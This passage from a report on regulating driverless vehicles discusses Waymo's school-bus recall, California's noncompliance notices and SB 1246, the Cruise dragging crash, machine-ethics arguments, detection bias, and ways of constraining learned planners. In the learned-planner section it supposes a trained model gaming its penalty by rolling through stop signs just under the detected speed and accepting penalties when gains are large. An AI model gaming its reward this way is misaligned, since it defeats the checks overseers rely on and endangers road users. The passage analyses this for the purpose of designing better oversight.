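Under outcome standards, an authority can refuse approval if it isn't convinced, but the company knows its software far better than the authority does, which weakens this check. The problem is worse with end-to-end systems, which may contain no written threshold to inspect. Mutual recognition could weaken the check further, because a manufacturer might apply to whichever authority asks the fewest questions. Some companies also want authorities to approve an ADS separately from the vehicle. The UK has pointed out that this would avoid repeated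 assessments, but that suppliers might withhold information and it could become unclear who is legally responsible.

Regulators could keep the safety case for most of the driving task and set figures in public for the few choices that mainly move risk from passengers to people outside the vehicle, such as the speed past a blocked view or the distance to a cyclist. The EU did something similar when it capped the speed of self-parking vehicles. For the remaining figures, authorities could require manufacturers to publish the thresholds and comparisons their safety cases depend on, even if the code stays secret. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the June texts as the beginning of a regulatory framework, not definitive validation of the technology. The second group of experts has until January 2029 to propose changes, and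 by then it should have records from real fleets to compare with what manufacturers promised.

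## What happens when a vehicle on the road breaks a rule

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo vehicle that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them and found the driver's seat empty. At the time, they could ticket only a human driver for a moving violation, so they told Waymo about the mistake.

A ticket is supposed to make a driver more careful. Changing how an automated vehicle drives takes more steps. Somebody has to notice and report the violation, engineers have to find the cause and change the software, and somebody has to check that the change worked. Until then, every vehicle with the same software may repeat the mistake. A successful change improves every vehicle in the fleet, which a ticket to a human driver can't do.

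### California's notice of noncompliance

California addressed traffic violations by vehicles with no one in the driver's seat through Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), which the governor signed in September 2024. Assemblymember Phil Ting's office (2024) said the bill would give the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) more information for adjusting companies' permits when problems recur. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who observes an alleged traffic violation may issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer, meaning here the company behind the ADS.

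According to the California Legislature (2026), a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance must identify at least the alleged violation, its date, time and location, and the vehicle's licence plate. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice where the vehicle carries its registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene; if the officer didn't stop the vehicle, the notice goes to the company's address.

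The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has asked for a priority review because the vehicle's driving appeared to put others at risk of injury. The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses the deadline.

The DMV then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to correct. The notice goes to the manufacturer because the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the behaviour, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. If the company can't correct it, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit. The new regulations also let the DMV limit a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, according to the department's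 *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

A notice carries no fine, but fines would probably achieve little. The school district in Austin, Texas, charges $300 for illegally passing a school bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo would owe $5,700 for the 19 violations the district documented, which is very little for a company of its size. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a documented record matters more because it lets the DMV act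 on patterns. Losing access to the freeways costs Waymo far more than any ticket.

The notice has weaknesses too. An officer has to see the violation, and officers see very few encounters between vehicles and pedestrians. The DMV also depends on the accused company to forward the notice. Neither of the DMV's documents provides for a public register, so people outside the department can't easily find out how many notices officers have issued since July or what followed. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, state senator Dave Cortese expected the rules to make little short-term difference to how companies operate.

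### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo's vehicles repeatedly broke this rule, even though it leaves little to judgement, unlike the duty to take due care.

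NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo vehicle came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It crossed in front of the bus, near children getting off, then turned left around it and passed the extended stop arm. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

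Waymo described the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A recall is the legal procedure for correcting a safety defect. No vehicle went back to a garage for this one, because Waymo owned them all and had updated their software before it filed the report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys a new software release widely |
| 22 September | A vehicle slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm goes in (the first known case of the fault) |
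| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo vehicles receive 12 citations related to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo committee decides to issue a correction ahead of the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo vehicle passes another stopped bus in Austin |
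| 23 January | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the recall worked |

Waymo reported that the fault had caused no collisions. The number of violations varies by source. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that by late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools nine. In November, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gave 19 and six. NHTSA asked Waymo for a broader set of incidents, including cases where a vehicle passed a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm.

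### How a vehicle fails to follow a clear rule

Waymo had designed its ADS to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The fault was that this rule could override the rule to wait for a stopped school bus. If the software classified a waiting Waymo vehicle as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, it could drive the vehicle past the bus while children were getting on or off.

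The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but according to Waymo it began causing trouble only after a release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Because the rules themselves had not changed, reviewing them one by one would not have revealed the fault. To catch it, Waymo would have had to rerun complete encounters with stopped buses after changing the prediction software. The correction stopped the ADS from putting the duty to clear the way above the duty to stay stopped.

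NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a different failure, which occurred on 12 January. A school bus had stopped on a wide road in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan advising the vehicle. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus.

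Reordering the rules could not have prevented this, because the vehicle was acting on a wrong answer about whether the rule applied. Engineers could prevent a remote assistant from overruling the vehicle's sensors when the sensors detect an extended stop arm. The vehicle would then sometimes wait behind a bus whose arm was stuck, but delaying its passengers is better than risking a child's death because of a wrong answer.

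Five human drivers in ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus that morning. Four drove by while the Waymo vehicle was still waiting, and the fifth followed it past the bus. Those drivers each made a separate decision, whereas the September fault was in software used by the whole fleet.

### Did the correction work?

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced its review of the recall, which covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished updating the fleet. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny. The review could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening it doesn't mean that the agency has found the correction inadequate.

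The correction may have reduced violations even if most of them came after it, because the fault had been on the road for only about two months before then. For example, if there were 20 violations in those two months and 27 in the nine school months that followed (both figures are invented), most would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have dropped from ten to three. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If all 27 fell in the four months before then, the rate would have been about seven a month in that period, a much smaller improvement.

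Waymo also says that its vehicles behave better around school buses than human drivers do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's chief safety officer pointed out that human drivers in Austin had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year before the district reduced the number. That is roughly 5,000 violations in half a school year, compared with about two dozen by Waymo vehicles. But Waymo did better only if its vehicles made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped buses. NHTSA asked the company how often its vehicles met stopped buses, and without the answer nobody can verify the claim.

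In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, which would have protected children sooner than changing the software. Waymo refused, and the next month it said its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's vehicles had committed at least four more violations by late January.

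The freeway incidents also recurred after a recall. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reported that Waymo vehicles were involved in 13 incidents around construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. This time Waymo did restrict its service, keeping the affected vehicles off highways until it had new software. They were back on freeways by November, when three of them entered another construction zone.

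A regulator could require a company to show that a correction works before the restriction ends. For school buses, the company would test the new software on a closed track and in simulation, approaching stopped buses from every direction, with remote assistants sometimes giving wrong answers. NHTSA began its formal review almost a year after Waymo finished the update, and it is checking the correction against incidents that happened in front of children.

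Outside evidence was available in Austin because the school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them. A pedestrian at an unmarked corner has no such camera. If a vehicle fails to yield to her, the best record is on the vehicle itself, and the company decides whether to look at it unless a law requires a report. The UN's rules on monitoring vehicles after approval could help if they cover repeated failures to yield as well as collisions.

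### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a girl who was running across the street to her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that she came from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, when other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she had got out of the last car in a queue and crossed in front of it. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

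A Waymo vehicle that hit a girl had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) before it slowed. The limit was 25 mph, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* on the news aggregator Head Topics. Waymo says the vehicle detected the girl immediately and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

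If those figures are right, the quick response probably spared her a worse injury. But the comparison is with a human driver "in this same situation", apparently including the same approach speed. It therefore measures reaction time and braking, not whether 17 mph was a suitable speed beside a queue of cars outside a school.

A slightly lower speed would have avoided hitting her. A vehicle that brakes from 17 mph and is still moving at 6 mph when it reaches her would have stopped in the same distance from about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). From 15 mph it would have stopped just short of her. Waymo couldn't have known this beforehand, since she might have stepped out a metre closer. But parents often let children out of cars on school streets, and driving 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about five and a half seconds longer.

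NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle used "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians, so driving below the speed limit may not have been enough. Engineers could set a lower speed for the half hour around drop-off than for the rest of the day.

### The San Francisco power cut

A rule that is sensible for one vehicle can cause serious trouble when hundreds follow it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions to wait for remote assistants to confirm what they should do, blocking traffic across the city. Head Topics reports that crews had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes, but Head Topics is an aggregator and so a weak source for these figures.

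Asking a person for help at an unfamiliar junction is cautious, and on an ordinary day the few vehicles that ask get quick answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 assistants each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can handle 60 a minute. If 600 vehicles reach junctions where the signals are out at the same time, the last one waits ten minutes, and it may have to ask again at the next junction. Human drivers are also less predictable when signals are out, but they don't have to wait for an assistant.

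Adding assistants helps only up to a point, because a company would have to staff for an emergency that may come once in several years. Engineers can also let vehicles treat a dark signal as a stop sign and ask for help only when something else is wrong, or a company can take its vehicles off the streets before the queue builds up. Any of these would also have to work when mobile networks are unreliable.

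### What SB 1246 adds

California's legislators responded to stalled vehicles with Senate Bill 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to CalMatters' summary, *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of vehicles that may need remote help at once. They must immediately send local technicians to crashes and other incidents, and to emergency officials who ask for them. If a fleet-wide failure may create a hazard or impede an emergency response, they must tell the affected cities where their vehicles are and send technicians to any vehicles they can't recover remotely.

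A city attorney or county counsel will be able to sue a company that breaks some of these duties, and the court may order the company to pay civil penalties to the city or county. Infobae reports that a company may be fined if its vehicle interferes with emergency services for more than 30 minutes. That threshold is far too long for someone in cardiac arrest. Technicians' response time will be the more useful figure, and the DMV must set guidelines for it by July 2028.

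Until then, fire and police services have the powers in the DMV's 2026 regulations. Local emergency officials can order companies to keep out of an area, and a company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes of receiving the order. It must also answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. These deadlines suit a fire on one street, but a vehicle waiting for an answer at a dark junction may be unable to leave in two minutes, so SB 1246 also provides for people who can move it.

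The law will also require companies to send the DMV data on obstructions and response times every quarter. The DMV will have to publish summary statistics, which will let the public compare how often each company's vehicles cause obstructions.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

Moving out of the way after a crash can be more dangerous than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless vehicle operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise vehicle braked, ran over her and stopped with her trapped underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started a fallback, a manoeuvre meant to bring the vehicle to a lower-risk state. The fallback was to pull over, so the vehicle drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 6 metres, causing severe injuries.

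Most drivers are taught to pull over after a minor collision, which protects people from a second crash. The Chinese standard for automated driving systems (ADS) also favours the roadside over stopping in the lane. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or in front of the vehicle. A driver who felt the car run over something would get out and look. An ADS that can't do that should stay where it is after hitting a pedestrian until somebody has checked under and in front of the vehicle.

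The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds to a collision. In 2024 the company admitted leaving the dragging out of a report to NHTSA and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Cruise could correct the software fault in weeks, but regulators can't judge a correction if the company conceals what went wrong. California's reporting deadlines are of little use unless regulators can check the reports, for example against the vehicle's recordings.

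### How Waymo's pedestrian record compares

Individual crashes and violations don't show whether pedestrians are safer with automated vehicles than with human drivers. Waymo claims a 92% reduction in crashes involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported the same reduction for crashes that injured a pedestrian, based on a comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities.

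Errors in the estimate for human drivers would have to be enormous to turn a 92% advantage into a disadvantage. Researchers outside the company also examined the method during peer review.

The study has limits, however. Its authors worked for the company whose vehicles they assessed. Police don't hear about every crash between a human driver and a pedestrian, so the researchers had to adjust the human figures for unreported crashes. The comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't cover road workers in freeway construction zones. The data end in January 2025, before Waymo released the software that drove past school buses.

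Crash rates also don't count violations that don't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so all of the violations could have happened without changing its pedestrian figures. A vehicle could also regularly pass within half a metre of people at the kerb without affecting those figures. A regulator who looked only at injury rates wouldn't see such problems until somebody was hurt.

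### Does a good average excuse repeated violations?

Waymo's supporters can make a serious argument for leaving its vehicles on the road while engineers correct them. Suppose human drivers would injure 50 pedestrians over a given distance and Waymo's vehicles would injure 4, which is 92% fewer. If regulators move a tenth of that driving back to human drivers, expected injuries rise from 4 to 8.6 (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50). A pause meant to protect children could therefore leave more pedestrians injured overall if passengers take human-driven cars instead.

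Waymo's pedestrian record compared with human drivers is a good reason not to ban the fleet because of one fault. It is a poor reason to leave the fault in place, because a regulator usually has other options, such as requiring the vehicles to avoid streets where school buses are loading. If that moves only 1% of the driving to human drivers, the expected injuries rise from four to about 4.5. The restriction is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise cause more than about 0.5 injuries over the same distance, or fewer but much worse ones.

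The average also doesn't show who benefits. An adult crossing at a junction may be much safer with Waymo's vehicles, while a child getting off a bus faces a new danger. Young children often can't judge the speed of a car, so the law requires traffic to stop for them. The adult's lower risk doesn't make up for the danger to the child, and a human driver with a clean record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

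Repetition matters more for a fleet than for a single driver. Unlike one person's violation, a software fault that makes one vehicle ignore a school bus's stop arm may make thousands of others do the same in similar circumstances. A single case should therefore prompt an immediate search for the cause, and a second case after the correction should lead to a restriction on the places or hours involved. Waymo's pedestrian record is a reason to keep that restriction narrow, but the company should have to show that the new software works before the restriction ends.

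## What rules cannot capture

Waymo could correct its school-bus fault because two rules were in the wrong order and engineers could change that order. Some philosophers think machine ethics also faces failures that no reordering or extra rule would fix. They mostly wrote about machines in general, or weapons, so their arguments need to be tested against situations on the street.

### Can anyone write morality down?

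The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made one such argument in 2015 against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), a philosophy blog, reconstructs it as two premises and a conclusion. With a vehicle in place of the weapon, it runs:

1. A vehicle can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can codify that judgement, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
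2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So a vehicle can't exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise they rely on other philosophers. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, went further. Particularism is the view that moral thought doesn't depend on having a stock of principles, and he argues for it mainly on the grounds that reasons change with their context. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes him as writing that something that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or may even be "a reason on the other side".

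When a pedestrian at the kerb waves, this is usually a reason for the vehicle to go, but not if she is waving to a friend across the street. If she is waving because a toddler has wandered into the road, it's a reason to stop.

Defenders of principles, whom philosophers call generalists, reply that reasons can vary in an orderly way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), they point to Kant, who arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law. An engineer could similarly treat the wave as permission only if the pedestrian is facing the vehicle, isn't warning anyone and has left the path clear. Dancy answers that even if such a principle happened to fit every case, it would be a "cosmic accident". An accidental fit is no problem for a regulator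 reviewing past drives, but one who has to approve the vehicle for next year should worry that the rule may not fit new cases.

The philosopher Richard Holton argues that moral principles contain an unspoken clause, "and that's it", meaning that nothing else in the situation overrides them. A human driver can often tell that nothing else matters, but an automated vehicle can only check for things its engineers anticipated, and they may not have anticipated a toddler behind a parked car.

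The argument against codes doesn't depend on Dancy's particularism. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains that a surprising number of writers reduce particularism to the claim that nobody should reach moral decisions "mechanically". Many generalists accept that claim too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a principle can be a useful guide even if applying it takes judgement and sensitivity. A programmer, however, has to supply the judgement as well as the principle.

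### A street is smaller than morality

The first premise is easier to attack. A robotaxi needs rules only for driving in a limited area, not for moral questions such as whether to keep a promise. These rules can be good guides without explaining why anything is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" defines success but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. Similarly, "pass parked cars at no more than 30 km/h" could be excellent guidance for a vehicle that doesn't understand why a child's life matters.

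Purves and colleagues also wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that might not apply to driverless cars. Part of their case rests on just war theory, which they take to require that combatants act for the right moral reasons. People on the road mostly need a vehicle to behave well, regardless of whether it acts for moral reasons.

A vehicle can make three kinds of mistake: it can overlook a pedestrian, give her safety too little weight, or brake too late. Only the second is a moral mistake, and a machine may make fewer of the other two than a person does. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. It's hard to see why the people at risk should prefer the soldier, and harder still to see why a pedestrian should prefer a driver who has better reasons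 but brakes later.

An operating area limits the roads, speeds and weather a vehicle has to handle, but it can't limit what people do there. Someone may kneel in the lane to help an injured cyclist, or stand in it to keep traffic away from a fallen power line. Stopping, the usual answer when a vehicle's rules don't cover a situation, has consequences too. In the version of the tree-branch example that Smith posted as *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, the car stops dead for a small branch, and the human drivers behind run into it.

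The argument from codifiability gives good reason to expect that cases that rules handle badly will keep arising, but it doesn't show that rules are the wrong tool for ordinary driving. A driver who abandoned rules and judged every encounter afresh might judge wisely, but a pedestrian at the kerb couldn't know what he would do, so a crude rule that she can predict may serve her better.

### Brundage's limits

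Miles Brundage drew a more modest conclusion in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014). He located the limits in the nature of ethics, in the limits of computers and in the complexity of the world. In substance:

1. To guarantee ethical behaviour, a machine would have to know the relevant facts, have values that don't conflict, and work out in time what they require.
2. No machine on a real street meets all these conditions.
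3. So machine ethics can make good behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it.

Missing knowledge is the easiest of these problems for a rule-maker to handle, because a rule can specify what to do when information is missing. A vehicle whose view is blocked by a double-parked SUV can still follow a speed limit based on how much of the street is hidden. The rule works without anyone knowing whether a child is behind the SUV, though it will often slow the vehicle when no one is there.

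Conflicting values are harder to capture in rules. A sound that alerts a blind pedestrian to a nearby electric vehicle will also wake people who live on the street. Better sensors wouldn't resolve this. A city could rank the two considerations or set a nighttime volume, but somebody would still lose something that mattered, and a person who complained wouldn't be mistaken about the facts.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) collects formal results on how hard moral reasoning can be to compute. In the worst cases, the computing time for reasoning about common knowledge grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A driver and a pedestrian rely on something like this when each knows that the other has seen them. Another result is that no program can decide, for every set of statements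 in a logic of what agents ought to bring about, whether the statements could all be true together.

Even without formal logic, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If eight other road users could each do one of five things next, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. With twelve road users, there are about 244 million. A vehicle that checked a million combinations a second (an invented speed) would need about 0.4 seconds for eight road users and about four minutes for twelve.

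In practice, planners ignore unlikely combinations of road users' movements, and they can slow the vehicle to gain time to compute and room to stop. Worst-case results are a poor guide to a typical junction, and people can't calculate every combination either. But each shortcut leaves something out. Engineers who limit the planner to the eight nearest road users have also decided that it will ignore the ninth, who may be a child running towards the road.

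Brundage's conclusion seems right but not very damaging. Nobody can guarantee that a human driver will behave well either, and regulators ask only that a vehicle be at least as safe as a careful human driver. Brundage's conclusion does count against anyone who presents a set of robot laws as proof that a vehicle will do no wrong.

### A 0.1% chance of a child

Brundage's first limit gets worse when it meets strict priority among rules. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the general problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Adapted to a planner, the argument is:

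1. A vehicle is never certain what is in front of it, so almost every path carries some risk of breaking the highest rule.
2. If every such risk counts, however small, the highest rule decides nearly everything and the others only break ties.
3. If only risks above a cut-off count, the cut-off is arbitrary, and risks below it can add up.
4. So strict priority either makes the lower rules idle or permits what it was supposed to forbid.

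Ethicists often avoid the problem of uncertain outcomes. Goodall remarks that most research on morality deals with single choices whose outcomes are known. Roboticists have had to deal with this uncertainty, and they use the term "inevitable collision state" for a position from which every possible movement leads to a crash. Goodall reports that a road vehicle can only reduce the probability of entering one.

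Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vehicle's perception system gives a 0.1% chance that a bag in the lane is a child, and that hitting a child causes a harm of 1. Driving on then has an expected harm of 0.001. Braking hard carries a one-in-10,000 chance that the car behind will hit the vehicle, with a harm of 0.1, so its expected harm is 0.00001. The table compares three policies when the rule about children ranks above every other rule.

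| Chance that the object is a child | Strict priority | Cut-off at 1% | Smaller expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| 0.1% | Brake | Drive on | Brake |
| 1 in a million | Brake | Drive on | Drive on |

At 0.1%, strict priority gives the right answer and the cut-off looks reckless. If the estimates are accurate, one in every 1,000 such objects is a child, and a fleet could meet 1,000 of them in a short time. Saving a child's life justifies a great many sudden stops. Strict priority goes wrong in the last row, where it endangers the people behind to avoid a risk a tenth as large as the one it creates, and it would do so even if the chance of a child were one in a billion.

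A lower cut-off would help, but Jackson and Smith have a further objection that applies to any cut-off. They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him, and he may be innocent. Suppose an absolutist permits the shot when the chance that he is innocent is low enough. If there are two such skiers on different slopes, the chance that each is innocent may be below the cut-off while the chance that at least one is innocent is above it. The theory would then permit each shot but forbid shooting both skiers.

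The same problem can arise on a littered street. If a vehicle passes ten objects, each with a 0.5% chance of being a child, every object falls below a 1% cut-off, but the chance that at least one is a child is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. A planner that looks two seconds ahead assesses one object at a time and drives on. One that looks twenty seconds ahead assesses the whole street as a single path, which the same rule forbids. An engineer could therefore relax the rule without changing its wording by shortening the planning horizon.

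In one reply, from 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argue that we owe duties of this kind to individuals separately, so there is no reason to add up the risks to different people. This view fits how many people think about rights, and it makes the planner consistent because the length of the horizon no longer matters. But it wouldn't satisfy an official responsible for the whole street, who can predict that a vehicle following the policy will hit a child, even though no particular child faces much risk.

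Another reply is to base the absolute rule on something the vehicle controls. The vehicle can't be sure of the facts that "never hit a child" depends on, but it could follow "never approach an unidentified object too fast to stop for it" mostly by tracking speed and distance, which it can measure well. Some uncertainty remains because somebody must still decide when an object counts as identified, but that test can be strict because the vehicle only has to slow down when an object fails it.

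The most practical answer is to gather more information, which a vehicle usually has time to do, unlike anyone in the skier case. If it slows from 50 to 40 km/h, its cameras get a few dozen better images, and the 0.1% estimate either falls close to zero or rises enough to justify stopping. Designers who keep strict priority should apply it only to large differences in risk and weigh small ones against other considerations. Deciding what counts as large is the same kind of choice as setting a weight, but at least designers make it once and openly, so a regulator can dispute it.

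### Equal rules, unequal eyesight

All of this assumes that a given probability means the same thing for every pedestrian, which may be false. If a vehicle's perception system detects some pedestrians less reliably than others, a rule that treats them all alike will protect them unequally.

Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested whether standard detection models work equally well for pedestrians of different skin tones in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They took street images from a large driving dataset, had people sort the pedestrians by skin tone, and ran the models on the images. The models were about five percentage points less accurate, on average, for people with darker skin. Giving some cases more weight in training reduced the gap but did not close it.

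Xinyue Li and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images and found a larger gap for age than for skin tone. In the first version of their paper, detection was 19.67% better for adults than for children, and 7.52% better for people with light skin than for people with dark skin. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reported that the proportion of undetected children was 20.14% higher than that of adults, and treated age as the main concern. It also reported significant differences in detection between men and women at night.

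These were research models working from single camera images. A robotaxi captures the same person many times a second, and usually has lidar and radar, which don't depend on visible skin tone as cameras do. The figures don't measure how often a Waymo vehicle overlooks a child. The age gap is the more worrying of the two for robotaxis, because a child is a smaller target for every sensor and is more easily hidden.

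Detecting a child slightly late can be enough to cause a collision. Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h with a person in its path 20 m ahead. It takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If it detects an adult at once, it stops about 4 m short. If it detects a child half a second later, it travels another 5.6 m before braking and hits the child at about 15 km/h. In both cases, the planner applies the same rule, "brake for anyone in your path", and ranks the two people equally.

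The German and EU bans on weighing people by age wouldn't cover software that detects some groups less well than others, because that software doesn't weigh one person against another. A regulator could address the problem by requiring manufacturers to report detection distance and delay separately for adults, children, wheelchair users and people with different skin tones, by day and by night. It should set a minimum for each group rather than only require equal performance, since a manufacturer could achieve equality by detecting adults less well.

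If a vehicle is safer than a human driver for every group of people, that is a fair defence against this objection. But until companies publish results by age, nobody outside them can check whether it is safer for children.

### Holding a learned driver to rules

An end-to-end system has no separate perception step that passes a list of pedestrians to a planner, and it may contain nothing that corresponds to "yield" or "pedestrian". Engineers can still apply rules to it during training, while it drives, or afterwards.

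Developers can penalise violations during training. In *CaRL* (2025), Bernhard Jaeger, Daniel Dauner and colleagues trained a planner in simulation, rewarding it mainly for how much of its route it completed. Some infractions ended the drive, and others multiplied the reward by a factor below one. The planner worked from a simplified picture of the scene rather than camera images, but developers can also use such penalties to train an end-to-end system.

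On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, the learned planner scored 91.3 out of 100 when the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it. A largely hand-written planner that Dauner and other colleagues presented in 2023 scored about 93 and 92. Learned planning has therefore come close to rule-based planning on a test where rule-based planners used to score much higher. But the score combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures, so we can't tell from it how often the planner broke any particular rule.

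A training penalty applies only to violations that the simulator detects. Suppose the simulator counts a failure to stop at a stop sign only when the vehicle's speed stays above 5 km/h. If rolling through saves two seconds, the model will probably learn to roll through at 4 km/h. Because the penalty is weighed against other rewards, the model may also learn to incur it whenever the gain is large enough. After training, the model has no line of code for stopping that someone could inspect.

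While the vehicle is driving, a separate program can check each path that the model proposes and replace any that break a rule. This restores an explicit limit that people can read. How much safety it adds depends on whether the model and the check fail together. If, to use invented figures, the model proposes a dangerous path in one encounter in 1,000 and the check misses 1% of those, one encounter in 100,000 goes wrong. But if half of the dangerous proposals occur because the cameras failed to detect a pedestrian, and the check relies on the same cameras, it will miss at least that half, and about one encounter in 2,000 will go wrong.

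The check also brings back the faults of written rules. It might reject a brief swerve over the centre line to avoid a fallen scooter rider, even though swerving would be the right choice. Engineers can restrict the check to the most serious rules, but then the model's compliance with the rest depends on its training.

Testing afterwards examines only how the system behaves, not how it works inside. Testers put it through many situations and score the result with the same formulas they would use for any other vehicle. A single score is not enough, because the learned planner that Chang and colleagues tested did worse than the hand-written one in ordinary scenes but better in scenes based on collision reports. Such tests can reveal a recurring fault without explaining it. Engineers then have to retrain the model, which may change its behaviour in other situations, so they need to repeat all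 the tests each time.

### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

Regulators have started to consider whether their regulations fit such systems. On 2 October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on the subject to the United Nations experts on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan says in the paper that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less, because they depend less on high-definition maps. It is also concerned that outsiders can see little of how the system reaches a decision, that engineers may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident.

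The last concern is directly relevant to enforcement. When Waymo's vehicles drove past stopped school buses, the company could identify which rule had taken precedence and which software release had caused the behavior. With an end-to-end system, it might have been able to say only that the new model passed stopped buses more often than the old one.

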